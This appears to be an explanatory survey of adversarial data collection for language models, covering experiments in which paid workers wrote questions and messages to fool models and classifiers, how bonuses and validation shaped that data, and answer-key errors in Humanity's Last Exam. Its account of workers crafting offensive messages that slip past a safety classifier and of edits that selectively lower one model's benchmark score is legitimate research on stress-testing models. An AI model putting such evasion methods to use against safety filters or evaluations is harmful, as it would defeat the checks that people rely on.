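Training a model on examples that people wrote to fool it usually makes it better at other such examples. Whether it also gets better at ordinary examples depends on what other data the requester trains it on and how often the requester gives workers a retrained model to fool. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used language models with a few hundred million parameters, tiny by today's standards.

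### A randomised trial

The most careful comparison is the trial by Kaushik and colleagues, in which workers earned a $0.15 bonus for each question that fooled the model. Of the 984 workers, 741 wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned these writers to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA (another language model), or to write questions without a model to fool. If workers had chosen their own task, those who enjoy beating a model might have picked the adversarial one, and their questions might have differed whichever task they did.

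All three groups saw passages from the same pool of 10,000, and each group wrote about 50,000 questions. The training sets were much smaller because the researchers kept only passages on which at least one question had fooled the model. For example, if two of a worker's five questions about a passage fooled BERT, those two went into a "fooled" set, two drawn at random from the five went into a "random" set, and two written about the same passage by the group that worked without a model went into a standard set. Each of the three BERT sets had about 11,300 training questions, and each ELECTRA set had about 14,600.

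Kaushik and colleagues then trained BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa ten times each on every set. They scored the models by exact match, the percentage of questions for which the model's answer is identical to the recorded one.

Training on questions that had fooled BERT improved RoBERTa's scores on the adversarial test sets from *Beat the AI*. On questions written to fool RoBERTa itself, it scored 21.9%, compared with 12.8% after training on standard questions. On questions written to fool BiDAF, an older and weaker model, it scored 46.3%, compared with 40.0%. But BERT did worse on the BiDAF questions after training on the questions that had fooled it (25.1%) than after training on standard ones (30.1%), and ELECTRA gained nothing from questions written to fool it.

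The researchers also tested the models on 12 outside datasets, which included questions about news stories, school textbooks and biomedical articles. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 after training on standard questions than after training on adversarial ones, which were written to fool it, and the difference was more than ten points on at least six. On the biomedical questions, it scored 35.1% after training on the standard questions and 23.5% after training on the adversarial ones. Averaged over all 12 datasets, training on adversarial rather than standard questions lowered BERT's score by 9.8 points and RoBERTa's by 5.9.

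### How workers write and what the requester keeps

The random set lets us split this loss into two parts. Workers in the adversarial group wrote both the fooled set and the random set, so a difference between those two comes from keeping only the successful attacks. A difference between the random set and the standard set comes mostly from how people write when they are trying to fool a model. The table gives exact match on the original test set, which contains held-out questions from the dataset Kaushik and colleagues used to train the target models.

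| Model trained | Only questions that fooled BERT | Random draw from the same workers | Standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.5% | 46.4% | 48.6% |
| RoBERTa | 41.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| ELECTRA | 41.0% | 52.6% | 55.7% |

BERT lost 14.1 points: 11.9 from discarding questions that failed to fool the target model and 2.2 from how workers wrote their questions. On the 12 outside datasets, discarding the failed questions accounted for 6.7 of BERT's 9.8 lost points. A requester who trains only on the successful questions therefore discards useful questions they paid for.

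Training only on the examples that fooled the model didn't clearly help on adversarial tests either. RoBERTa did about as well on the *Beat the AI* questions when trained on the random set. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool the model might matter more than succeeding.

The comparison between the fooled set and the random set is imperfect. The random set contains some successful attacks, and all its questions are about passages on which at least one attack worked. The fooled set may also contain more questions with a wrong recorded answer, because the software counts a correct reply to such a question as a model failure.

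None of the new sets was a good substitute for the original training data. BERT scored 66.1% on the original test set after training on the same number of original questions. When the researchers added any one of the new sets to all 23,100 original questions, BERT scored about 72%. On the outside datasets, training on questions that had fooled a model instead of standard ones lowered scores by an average of 9.8 points, or 6.1 points when the original questions were mixed in.

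### What the workers asked about

Workers trying to fool a model asked fewer "when" and "who" questions and more "what" questions than workers without a model to fool. Kaushik and colleagues counted the first words of the questions in each BERT validation set, a group of 1,130 questions held back from training. "When" began 148 questions in the standard set, 103 in the random set and 50 in the fooled set. The counts for "who" were 220, 182 and 159, and those for "what" were 416, 492 and 587.

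BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so workers who noticed had a reason to ask about something else. The random set includes failed attacks, so the filter alone can't explain the shift there. Workers were also changing what they wrote, as expected given the bonus, though the counts don't show whether individual workers kept repeating one trick.

Questions that needed numerical reasoning also became more common. In samples of 100, the researchers found seven in the standard set, 18 in the random set and 11 in the fooled set. One worker ignored the instruction not to ask about the text itself and asked for the number one less than the largest number in the passage. Validators removed most questions like this, but some remained in the final data.

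These numerical questions might partly explain why adversarial training helped on one of the 12 outside datasets, DROP. Many DROP questions require counting or arithmetic, and its workers had to write questions that BiDAF got wrong. RoBERTa scored 24.4% on DROP after standard training, 34.1% with the fooled set and 38.1% with the random set. Numerical questions can't explain the whole gain, because the workers who faced ELECTRA asked no more of them than the standard group did, and a random draw of their questions still raised RoBERTa's DROP score by about seven points. Part of the gain may have occurred because people wrote both DROP and the adversarial training questions to fool a model.

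Kaushik and colleagues suggested asking workers to edit existing questions until the model fails. The edited questions should stay closer in subject to the originals, but the trial didn't test this approach.

### What the trial says about the bonus

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus. Workers in the adversarial groups saw the model's answers and earned extra money for fooling it, while the standard group had neither the model nor the bonus. The extra questions about numbers could come from the money, the feedback, or the challenge. To isolate the bonus, the trial would need another group that tries to fool the same model for flat pay.

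An earlier experiment shows that people change what they write even without a cash reward for each success. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked workers to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. Workers earned a point with no monetary value for each success, though the researchers paid some bonuses for good effort.

Workers used fewer obvious insults when they had to fool the classifier. About 18% of messages in a standard collection contained profanity, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. Figurative language, such as calling people "snakes hiding in the grass", can insult without using an offensive word. In a hand-labelled sample, it appeared in 19% of first-round adversarial messages and 11% of standard ones. Some of the difference comes from selection, because the adversarial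 set contained only messages that had fooled the classifier. The experiment had no group that earned money for each success, so it can't show what a bonus would have added.

### Adversarial examples as an addition

Dinan and colleagues retrained their classifier after each of three rounds, using 1,000 new adversarial messages a round, and trained a comparison classifier on the same number of standard messages. Both training sets also included harmless chat and comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The researchers scored the classifiers with F1, which here combines the share of flagged messages that were offensive with the share of offensive messages that were flagged.

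The adversarial classifier scored 59.9 on third-round adversarial messages, while the standard one scored 13.7. But the adversarial classifier did worse on messages from the standard collection, where it scored 83.7 against 88.0, and on the Wikipedia comments, where it scored 78.0 against 82.1. It had started to flag too much harmless text. Before any of this training, 15% of the Wikipedia comments that the classifier flagged were harmless, and it caught 82% of the offensive ones. After three adversarial rounds, those figures were 29% and 86%. A service that hides flagged comments automatically could be worse off with that change.

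In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues found that training a model only on adversarial questions lowered its score on ordinary ones, and that the drop was larger when the adversarial questions had fooled a stronger model. Workers trying to fool a stronger model write questions less like the ones people would normally ask. The researchers trained RoBERTa separately on four sets of 10,000 questions and tested it on ordinary questions from SQuAD. Its word-overlap score was 82.8 after training on SQuAD questions, 80.0 after training on questions that had fooled BiDAF, 75.1 on those that had fooled BERT, and 72.1 on those that had fooled RoBERTa.

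The loss disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added each batch to the full SQuAD training set of about 87,600 questions. RoBERTa then scored 86.5 to 86.7 on ordinary SQuAD questions, compared with 86.3 without any adversarial data. On the questions written to fool RoBERTa, adding the batch aimed at that model raised its score from 26.7 to 45.9. Models trained on Kaushik and colleagues' mixtures still did worse on most outside datasets, but that was a harder test. SQuAD supplied most of the training data in Bartolo's mixtures, so answering more SQuAD questions is easier than answering questions about a biomedical article.

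Questions that fool an old model can still be useful for training a newer one. On questions written to fool RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 39.9 after training on questions that had fooled BiDAF, and 41.0 after training on questions that had fooled RoBERTa itself. This matters for the budget because attacks on a weak model are easier to find. But some of the failures the requester paid for were specific to one copy of a model. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed, and it correctly answered about 19% of the test questions that had fooled the first copy.

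In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested whether adversarial examples could replace ordinary ones. They had collected about 163,000 training examples over three rounds, paying a bonus for each model failure that validators confirmed. They trained RoBERTa separately on two equal-sized sets. One contained about 943,000 standard inference examples, and in the other, the adversarial examples replaced about a sixth of those.

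Accuracy on the two standard inference datasets barely changed, at about 93% and 91% with either training set. Accuracy on adversarial examples rose from 48.0% to 73.3% for the first round, from 24.8% to 42.4% for the second and from 31.1% to 40.5% for the third. When a requester already has nearly a million ordinary examples, removing a sixth of them apparently reduces accuracy very little, so even a narrow set of new examples can be more valuable than the ones removed.

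Nie and colleagues also used stress tests that other researchers had built to check particular skills. Adding the adversarial examples to RoBERTa's training data raised its score on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but its scores on negation and misleading word overlap hardly changed. Numbers featured in 38% of the first-round examples that the researchers analysed and 32% of those from the second round. The model therefore improved most on one of the skills that workers had attacked most often, although some of the gain may come from the larger training set.

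Nie and colleagues disagreed with Kaushik's team about the value of successful attacks. They found that examples that had fooled the model and been confirmed by validators were much better for training than unverified ones. More thorough checking may be one reason for the different results, since at least two people had to confirm each successful attack in Nie's data, whereas validators saw only about a fifth of the questions in the Kaushik trial. If wrong answers were partly why Kaushik's successful attacks made poor training data, confirming every attack would remove many of those errors. The unverified examples in Nie's study could also contain errors.

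The experiments with mixtures are probably the better guide for today's large language models, because a requester would normally add adversarial examples to a lot of other training data. The gains may differ in size, though, because BERT and RoBERTa were each trained on one narrow task at a time, and many of the questions that fooled them would be easy for a current model.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

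The Kaushik trial collected its data in one round, so the model that workers tried to fool was never retrained on their examples. Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that one round was too short a test. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, they ran 20 rounds of collection for natural language inference and compared three methods. Some workers wrote examples without a model, some faced a model that stayed the same, and others faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Workers who faced a model earned a bonus for each failure that validators confirmed.

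Twenty rounds on a normal dataset would have taken years, so the researchers had workers write statements about only ten paragraphs of text. Workers wrote 550 statements per method in each round, and a round took about a day. After twenty rounds, each method had 11,000 statements, of which validators approved between 6,900 and 7,700.

To test the results, three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 statements about the same paragraphs without trying to fool a model. After each round, the team trained a model on all the approved statements from each method, including those that had not fooled a model.

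Models trained on standard data were the most accurate for the first four rounds. Their accuracy then levelled off, and models trained on both kinds of adversarial data overtook them. By round 20, the model trained on statements written to fool a changing target model was right 84.4% of the time, compared with about 79% for the model trained on standard statements and 93.2% for people. The adversarially trained model made 26% fewer errors than the standard one, even though it had fewer approved examples.

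This study is especially useful because some workers faced an unchanging model. Like the workers who faced the retrained model, they had a bonus and could see the model's answers, so the difference between the two methods comes mainly from the retraining. Data collected against the unchanging model did significantly worse than data collected against the retrained one, but still better than standard data. The comparison with standard data has the same problem as the Kaushik trial, since workers got the bonus and the model together.

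The data from the changing target also contained fewer artifacts than standard data. A model that saw only the workers' statements, without the paragraphs, guessed the right label 75.4% of the time in the standard data and 69.7% in the data from the changing target. The adversarial statements were also longer, averaging 12.1 words instead of 10.1, and more varied. Wallace and colleagues suggested that varied, difficult examples are hard to learn from in small numbers and become more useful as the set grows.

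The advantage was smaller for a different model, ALBERT, trained on the same data. ALBERT scored 69.1% before training on any of the new statements, 83.1% with the standard ones, 84.6% with those aimed at the unchanging model and 85.8% with those aimed at the changing one. Most of the improvement therefore came from having any examples about these ten paragraphs. With roughly 700 training statements for each paragraph, the workers may have covered most of what could be asked, which would be much harder on a task with millions of possible texts.

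### Why more rounds can repair the damage

*Performative Prediction* (2023) calls it a "data feedback loop" when one model's output shapes the next model's training data. It describes dynamic benchmarks, which grow by adding the failures of current models, as an attempt to make good use of such a loop. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) worked out how much such a loop can be guaranteed to achieve.

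They assume that a perfect model exists, but that training can leave an error rate of up to ε on the data the model learned from. They also assume that workers can find all of a model's mistakes and submit them in proportion to how common they are. Suppose ε is 1%, and the requester mixes the ordinary data and each new batch of mistakes in equal shares.

A single round of training on a model's mistakes can make the next model worse on ordinary data. Suppose the first model trains on ordinary data and is wrong on up to 1% of cases. The second trains on a mixture that is half ordinary data and half the first model's mistakes. Its error rate on the mixture is at most 1%, but if all those errors fall in the ordinary half, it could be wrong on up to 2% of ordinary cases, twice the first model's limit.

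But the second model can repeat at most 2% of the first model's mistakes, which is 0.02% of all cases. The third trains on a mixture of ordinary data and both sets of mistakes, with a third of each. By the same reasoning, it shares at most 0.03% of cases with the first model's mistakes and 0.06% with the second's. If the three models vote, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them make a mistake on the same case. That can happen on at most

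0.02% + 0.03% + 0.06% = 0.11%

of cases, or 11ε² in general. Each later model may be worse than the first on ordinary cases, but they fail in different places, so the vote is far more accurate than any one of them is guaranteed to be.

The guarantee covers only the first three rounds. Shirali and colleagues constructed cases in which the vote's error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds are run. Each new batch makes the earlier ones a smaller share of the data, so a later model can lose what an earlier one learned. A more complicated design runs three sets of three rounds and combines the results, which reduces the error to the order of ε³.

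They also simulated the process on two datasets, one of small photographs and one of inference examples. Instead of hiring workers, they gave more weight to the examples each model got wrong. The vote's error levelled off above zero even though a perfect answer was possible, and runs that started badly tended to stay bad.

The gains that Wallace and colleagues saw long after the third round don't contradict this. The theory describes the worst case, and 550 statements are a small batch, so several of their rounds may equal one round in the theory. They also trained a single model on all the data instead of taking a vote among several, so the calculation explains their result only by analogy.

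Pay can break the assumption about workers more easily than the others. Suppose that 60% of the first model's mistakes involve dates and 40% involve negation, but every worker submits dates because that trick earns the bonus fastest. The second model then has no new examples of negation and may repeat all of those mistakes. The two models could share errors on 0.4% of cases from negation alone, 20 times the limit of 0.02%. Further rounds can help because retraining makes the date trick less profitable, an effect the theory doesn't include.

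Shirali and colleagues found that random labels do more lasting harm. No model can learn to predict them, so the process keeps recording the randomly labeled examples as failures and adding more of them to the data. If these examples are more common at the start than the errors that training normally leaves, they can soon make up a large part of the training set, and the model may get worse at the cases it could have learned.

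## How can a requester tell a real model error from a bad example?

Random labels are an extreme case of a common problem. Even an honest worker who writes hundreds of questions will sometimes highlight the wrong answer or ask a question that has two good answers. If the model gives a different answer, the requester may pay a bonus for the worker's mistake.

### Why the problem grows as models improve

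Suppose that a share *e* of the submitted examples have a bad key, meaning that the recorded answer is wrong. The model disagrees with a bad key with probability *d*, and it gets good examples wrong with probability *a*. The share of supposed failures that are really bad examples is then

e × d / (e × d + (1 − e) × a)

The term *e* × *d* is the share of examples that are bad and on which the model disagreed with the key, and (1 − *e*) × *a* is the share that are real model errors. As a model improves, *a* falls but *d* stays high, because a model that usually answers correctly will usually disagree with a wrong key. The table shows the effect on 10,000 examples if 5% have a bad key and the model disagrees with 90% of the bad keys.

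| Model's error rate on good examples | Real errors | Bad examples counted as errors | Bad share of supposed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,850 | 450 | 14% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 5% | 475 | 450 | 49% |
| 2% | 190 | 450 | 70% |

The workers are just as careful in the last row as in the first. To get back to 14% with the strongest model, the requester would have to cut the share of bad keys from 5% to about 0.35%. Better models therefore make validation more important.

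Ambiguous questions do slightly less damage, because the model will sometimes happen to choose the worker's answer. If 5% of questions have two defensible answers and the model disagrees with the worker on half of these, they make up 57% of its supposed failures when its error rate on the other questions is 2%.

A fooling bonus can also raise the share of bad keys. With a bonus of $0.15 per failure, a question with a bad key earns 13.5 cents on average, while a good question earns 4.5 cents against the weakest model in the table and 0.3 cents against the strongest. A worker who writes more of whatever earned money last time will drift towards bad questions, perhaps without knowing what is wrong with them. If the share of bad keys rises from 5% to 20%, bad keys account for 92% of the strongest model's supposed failures.

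The error rate that matters is the one on the questions people submit. Skilled workers who know where a model is weak can raise that rate far above the model's error rate on ordinary questions.

The same arithmetic complicates the confidence-weighted bonus in Beat the Machine. If a classifier's confidence is accurate and the same 5% of keys are bad, bad examples would make up about 16% of the supposed failures at 75% confidence and 83% at 99%. Because the bonus rises with confidence, the largest payments would go to the claims that most need checking.

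### Checking before paying

For Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues gave workers a short text and asked them to write a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, based on the text. Workers could try up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. They earned the bonus only after validators confirmed that the model had failed.

Two validators checked each statement that fooled the model. If both agreed with the writer, the statement counted as a model error. If only one did, a third validator broke the tie. If two validators agreed on a different label, their label replaced the writer's, and the researchers used the statement only for training. They threw out statements on which nobody agreed.

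These decisions can be close. In one example that was kept, the text describes an Indian politician, Kota Ramakrishna Karanth, whose brother was a novelist. The worker wrote that Karanth "has a brother who was a novelist and a politician". This is neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect, because the text doesn't say whether the brother went into politics. The model labeled the statement correct, and so did one of the three validators.

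The results match the pattern in the table. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of statements, and validators confirmed 18.3% as real errors. In the second round, with a stronger model, those figures were 16.6% and 8.1%. Confirmed errors fell by more than half, but unconfirmed disagreements fell only from 11.4% to 8.5% of all statements, so their share of all disagreements rose from 38% to 51%. The third round used another improved model but more varied texts, and its results were about the same as the second round's.

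Some of the unconfirmed failures were probably real, because workers have to write harder statements as models improve, and validators will get more of those wrong too. Even so, a requester who had paid for every failure the software flagged would have spent about half of the later bonuses on unconfirmed ones. Checking also took a lot of work. With half of the candidates unconfirmed and at least two people reading each one, every confirmed error took about four readings.

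Validators' mistakes matter more when real errors are rare. Suppose a validator approves 90% of real errors but also 10% of bad examples. For the strongest model in the table, the validator would approve 171 of the 190 real errors and 45 of the 450 bad examples, so 21% of the approved failures would be bad examples. If two validators have to approve each example and their mistakes are independent, that share drops to about 3%, but the requester also loses 19% of the real errors. In practice the mistakes won't be fully independent, because a subtle flaw that misleads one reader can easily mislead another.

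*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for mistakes of this kind when people judge whether a model's answers are right. Applied to supposed failures, it estimates the share that are real as

(r − α) / (s − α)

where r is the share that validators approve, s is the chance that they approve a real error, and α is the chance that they approve a bad example. In the example with one validator, they approve 216 of 640 supposed failures, or 33.75%. The formula gives (0.3375 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 29.7%, which is the correct 190. This repairs the count but doesn't reveal which 45 of the 216 approved examples are bad. The requester also has to know how often the validators are wrong, for instance by giving them some examples that experts have already settled.

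Requiring validators to agree also removes questions on which careful people differ. That may be acceptable for reading comprehension, but it is a larger problem when validators judge replies for harm, because they may disagree about what counts as harmful.

### When the software misses an error

Validators who check only the recorded failures can't find errors that the software missed. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), one of the teams in the 2022 DADC shared task, describe this problem from the workers' side in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. The shared task used the same 40% word-overlap threshold as the Kaushik trial. The target model stayed the same throughout, and people validated the successful attacks afterwards.

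Dynabench recorded 47 model failures on the team's 100 questions, but the team itself counted 55. The software had missed ten real errors, and two of the failures it recorded were bad examples because the team had highlighted the wrong answer. That small share of bad examples is what the formula would predict for careful writers who fool the model about half the time.

One of the missed errors was on the question "What was Eric Fellner working on?" The correct answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", which is a different film. All four words of the model's answer appear in the seven-word correct answer, so the overlap score is about 73%. For another question, the model gave 3:30 pm instead of 6:00 pm as the time until which a walkway was open to pedestrians. Dynabench accepted that answer too because enough of the other words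 matched.

The team noticed that the model tended to give short answers and started asking questions that called for long ones, such as the "full location" of a television plot. These questions expose a real weakness, but they also show how workers might exploit the score. When every word of the model's answer appears in the worker's, the score falls below 40% only if the worker's answer is more than four times as long. A worker could therefore turn a correct two-word reply into a failure by highlighting a nine-word phrase around it.

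The winning team, a group of linguists and computer scientists called longhorns, finished with a model error rate of 62%, according to the proceedings, *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022). That is far above the rates that crowdworkers reached in Adversarial NLI, though the task and model were different. In the team of Romero Diaz and colleagues, who all had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing, a person working alone needed nearly 26 minutes for each recorded success, which would cost about $6.40 at $15 an hour. Pairs used 46 minutes of combined working time per success, and groups of three used 74.

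Romero Diaz and colleagues also thought that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little use in practice. They suggested that platforms give writers a score for naturalness, and that a language model could replace or support the overlap score. A language model could tell a film from its sequel, but it would make mistakes too, and workers earning a bonus would have a reason to find them.

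### Paying for questions that people can answer

A requester can also tie the writer's pay to the validators' verdict, with a bonus only for questions that are both difficult and clear. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) did this in *QuALITY*, a test of whether models can understand long texts. They hired 22 freelance writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to write multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of up to 6,000 words.

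Readers under time pressure took the place of a target model, because models of the time did so badly on texts of this length that the writers would have learned very little from their failures. Five people each had 45 seconds to find the answer by skimming or searching the text. Another three to five people read the whole text without a time limit, answered the question, and said whether it had a single best answer.

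| Role | Base pay | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | $12.50 for ten questions | $1.20 for each question that most untimed readers answered as intended and called clear, and most timed readers got wrong |
| Timed reader | $2.25 for ten questions | $0.20 for each correct answer |
| Untimed reader | $6.50 for 20 questions | $0.50 for each question on which both their answer and their verdict on its clarity matched the majority |

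Writers earned the bonus on an average of 4.2 questions out of ten, which brought their pay to about $21 an hour. They got detailed feedback after each round. Pang and colleagues dropped two writers whose questions too often failed the tests.

Under this rule, a bad key is unlikely to earn the bonus. The timed readers will probably disagree with it, but most of the untimed readers have to agree with it. If each of three untimed readers has an independent 10% chance of choosing the same wrong answer as the key, most of them will agree with it less than 3% of the time. By contrast, if the model disagrees with 90% of bad keys, a plain fooling bonus rewards 90% of them.

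The checking was expensive. Writers' pay and fees came to $2.10 per question written, but each question in the final dataset cost $9.10. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 passed the checks, and timed readers had failed on about half of those.

Even this process left some doubtful questions. When three new people answered a sample, the majority answer matched the recorded one on 97.0% of the easy questions but only 89.1% of the hard ones. Careful readers make more mistakes on hard questions, so not all of that gap comes from wrong recorded answers. But any rule that selects questions because people get them wrong will also select some whose recorded answer is wrong.

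The readers' pay had weaknesses too. A bonus for matching the majority rewards readers for predicting what others will say, even when they believe something else. If an untimed reader disagreed with the writers on at least 40% of the questions about a text, the researchers gave the task to someone else and replaced the first reader's answers. This guards against careless readers, but it also biases the results towards the writers' answer key. The timed readers also got better at searching, and their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, so the difficulty bonus became harder to earn as the project went on.

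GPQA, a 2023 set of very difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, compared people with different expertise, whereas QuALITY compared people given different amounts of time. GPQA's question writers earned bonuses when other experts in the subject agreed with their answer and when skilled people from other fields got it wrong, so they earned the most for questions that separated the two groups. A question that both groups get wrong may be bad, or too obscure for anyone to check, and one that both get right is too easy. The drawback is that the requester has to find and pay several highly qualified people for each question.

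### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge released in 2025, had a much larger prize budget and a lighter check on the answers. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Contributors could also become co-authors of the paper.

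Each question had to stump several leading models before it went to human reviewers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models. By the formula, if 5% of the 70,000 questions had a wrong answer key and 90% of those stumped the models, 3,150 of the 13,000 would have had wrong keys before review, or nearly one in four.

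The reviewers were therefore the main protection against bad answer keys, but they didn't have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. Scale AI published a sample question about how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. A biologist could easily spend more than five minutes finding the answer. The organisers wanted questions that only specialists could answer, which are also the hardest to review quickly.

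The prizes went to the questions the organisers considered best, so contributors had a reason to care about more than fooling the models. But a reviewer who can't check an answer has to judge a question partly by how convincing it looks.

The first public release had 3,000 questions. The organisers then ran a bug bounty until March 21, 2025, offering rewards for reports of serious errors in the questions. Only the first person to report an error could earn a reward. The organisers decided the amount and didn't guarantee payment for any report. The bounty gave outsiders a financial reason to look for wrong answer keys, whereas the original prizes had rewarded people for getting questions accepted.

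According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research lab FutureHouse used AI tools and human reviewers to check the exam's biology and chemistry answers against published literature. It judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

Phan and colleagues replied with their own audits and estimated that experts disagreed with the recorded answer on 15.4% of the public questions. In biology, chemistry and health, the figure was 18% when several reviewers considered each question and 25% when a single reviewer's objection was enough. They argued that a lone reviewer may not know about an old paper or a practical detail that supports the recorded answer.

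That objection to FutureHouse's figure is fair and probably explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%. An expert who disagrees with the answer key may be mistaken, but roughly one question in seven is still in dispute by the organisers' own estimate.

Wrong answer keys make the test a worse guide to what models get wrong as the models improve. At release, the leading models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, so bad keys hardly affected the comparison between them. Suppose that 15% of the keys are wrong and a model disagrees with 90% of those. If it also fails on 90% of the good questions, bad keys account for 15% of its apparent failures. For a later model that fails on only 10% of the good questions, they account for 61%. Phan and colleagues planned an updated version, HLE-Rolling, with corrections and new questions.

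The most thorough revision so far came from the Chinese technology company Alibaba in February 2026. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in the public set. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written explanation separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and reviewers looked closely at questions where the models' answers differed sharply from the recorded one. When a question seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision.

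The team approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions fixed the wording of a question or its explanation, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. The uncertain questions aren't necessarily bad either. Some needed specialists the team didn't have, and others came from subjects where experts rely more on convention or judgement.

Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised test. On questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. Much of the apparent model failure on those questions therefore came from the faulty wording or answers.

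The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Reviewers used the models' answers to help choose which questions to examine and to suggest some of the corrections, so the revised answer keys may lean towards the answers models already give. Human experts had the final say on every revision, which limits this bias. Some of the researchers also work on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. An independent team could test for the bias by correcting a sample of the questions without seeing any model's answers.

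## Are examples written to fool a model narrow or unfair as tests?

Even if validators removed every bad example, a benchmark of adversarial questions could still be unfair. Each question is included because one particular model got it wrong, so every other model is tested on that model's weaknesses.

### How the target affects the ranking

Suppose Model A gets 100 out of 1,000 ordinary questions wrong and Model B gets 200 wrong, including 50 that A also gets wrong. A requester who targets A and keeps only the questions that fool it has a test of 100 questions. The table also includes a closely related model that gets 80 of those 100 questions wrong.

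| Model | Errors on 1,000 ordinary questions | Errors on the 100 questions that fooled A | Score on the adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| A's relative | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| B | 200 | 50 | 50% |

B makes twice as many mistakes as A but scores far higher on this test, because a model's score depends only on how many of A's errors it shares. B's other 150 errors don't count, since the test leaves out questions A answered correctly. If the requester had targeted B instead, A would have scored 75% and B zero.

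Nie and colleagues found something similar when they trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same two standard inference datasets and tested them on all three rounds of Adversarial NLI.

| Model | MultiNLI, a standard dataset | Round 1 (BERT as target) | Round 2 (RoBERTa as target) | Round 3 (RoBERTa as target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

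RoBERTa was better than BERT on ordinary examples but worse on the rounds aimed at RoBERTa. The second-round gap is small enough to be chance, but the third-round gap is probably real. The targets in those rounds were RoBERTa models with extra training data, not the RoBERTa model in the table, and they scored 19.3% and 20.4%. They scored above zero because the researchers switched at random between several copies while workers were writing.

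### Selection without workers

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the effect of the target model on a larger scale, with 18 language models. In most of their experiments, they took four existing datasets, two for natural language inference and two of multiple-choice commonsense questions, and removed the examples that were easy for a chosen target model. These experiments involved no new writing or bonuses.

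They did this with an algorithm called AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers on the target model's internal representations of the examples, removes the examples these classifiers usually get right, and repeats this on the rest. The researchers filtered each dataset with each model in turn, then tested all 18 models on what remained.

Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI before filtering. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%; guessing would score about 33%. The ranking of the models changed depending on which model the researchers used for filtering. A model usually fell several places when they tested it on data filtered with a separately trained copy of it. The weakest models were exceptions because they had little or no room to fall.

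Some of the reshuffling is noise, because a few questions can change the order when the scores are close. But noise alone would have moved some models up, and no model rose in the ranking on a test filtered with its own copy.

The filter also kept more of the examples that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each example in the inference datasets, and an example counted as valid if at least three agreed on the label. The stronger the target model, the less people agreed on the examples that remained. A test made up entirely of valid examples can therefore still rank models mostly on disputed ones.

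Phang and colleagues found weaker evidence of target bias in data that workers wrote. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored close to chance, while RoBERTa, the target, scored well below chance. The questions from *Beat the AI* were harder for every model when workers wrote them to fool a stronger target. But only two of the 18 models were targets in these datasets, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion about how much being the target lowers a model's score.

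In a workshop version of the paper, Phang and colleagues (2022) added a third method, TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms until the model changes its answer. They reported that all three methods could make tests harder and that model rankings could depend heavily on which model was targeted, but the published abstract gives no separate figures for TextFooler.

More recent work suggests that rewording can still single out one model. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky and Gureeva (2025) made small edits to questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, without changing their meaning. Some edits lowered one model's score while barely affecting others, and could change the models' ranking.

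### What fooled the models in Adversarial NLI

A test can also be narrow in what it covers. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, examined this for Adversarial NLI, which Williams and Kiela had helped create. A linguistics expert spent several hundred hours labelling 3,200 examples with the kinds of reasoning needed to reach the right answer. A second expert labelled 200 of them, and the two agreed 92% of the time on whether a broad category applied.

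The table gives the share of examples in each round that needed each kind of reasoning. One example can need several.

| Kind of reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic inference, such as negation and comparison | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Working out who or what a word refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
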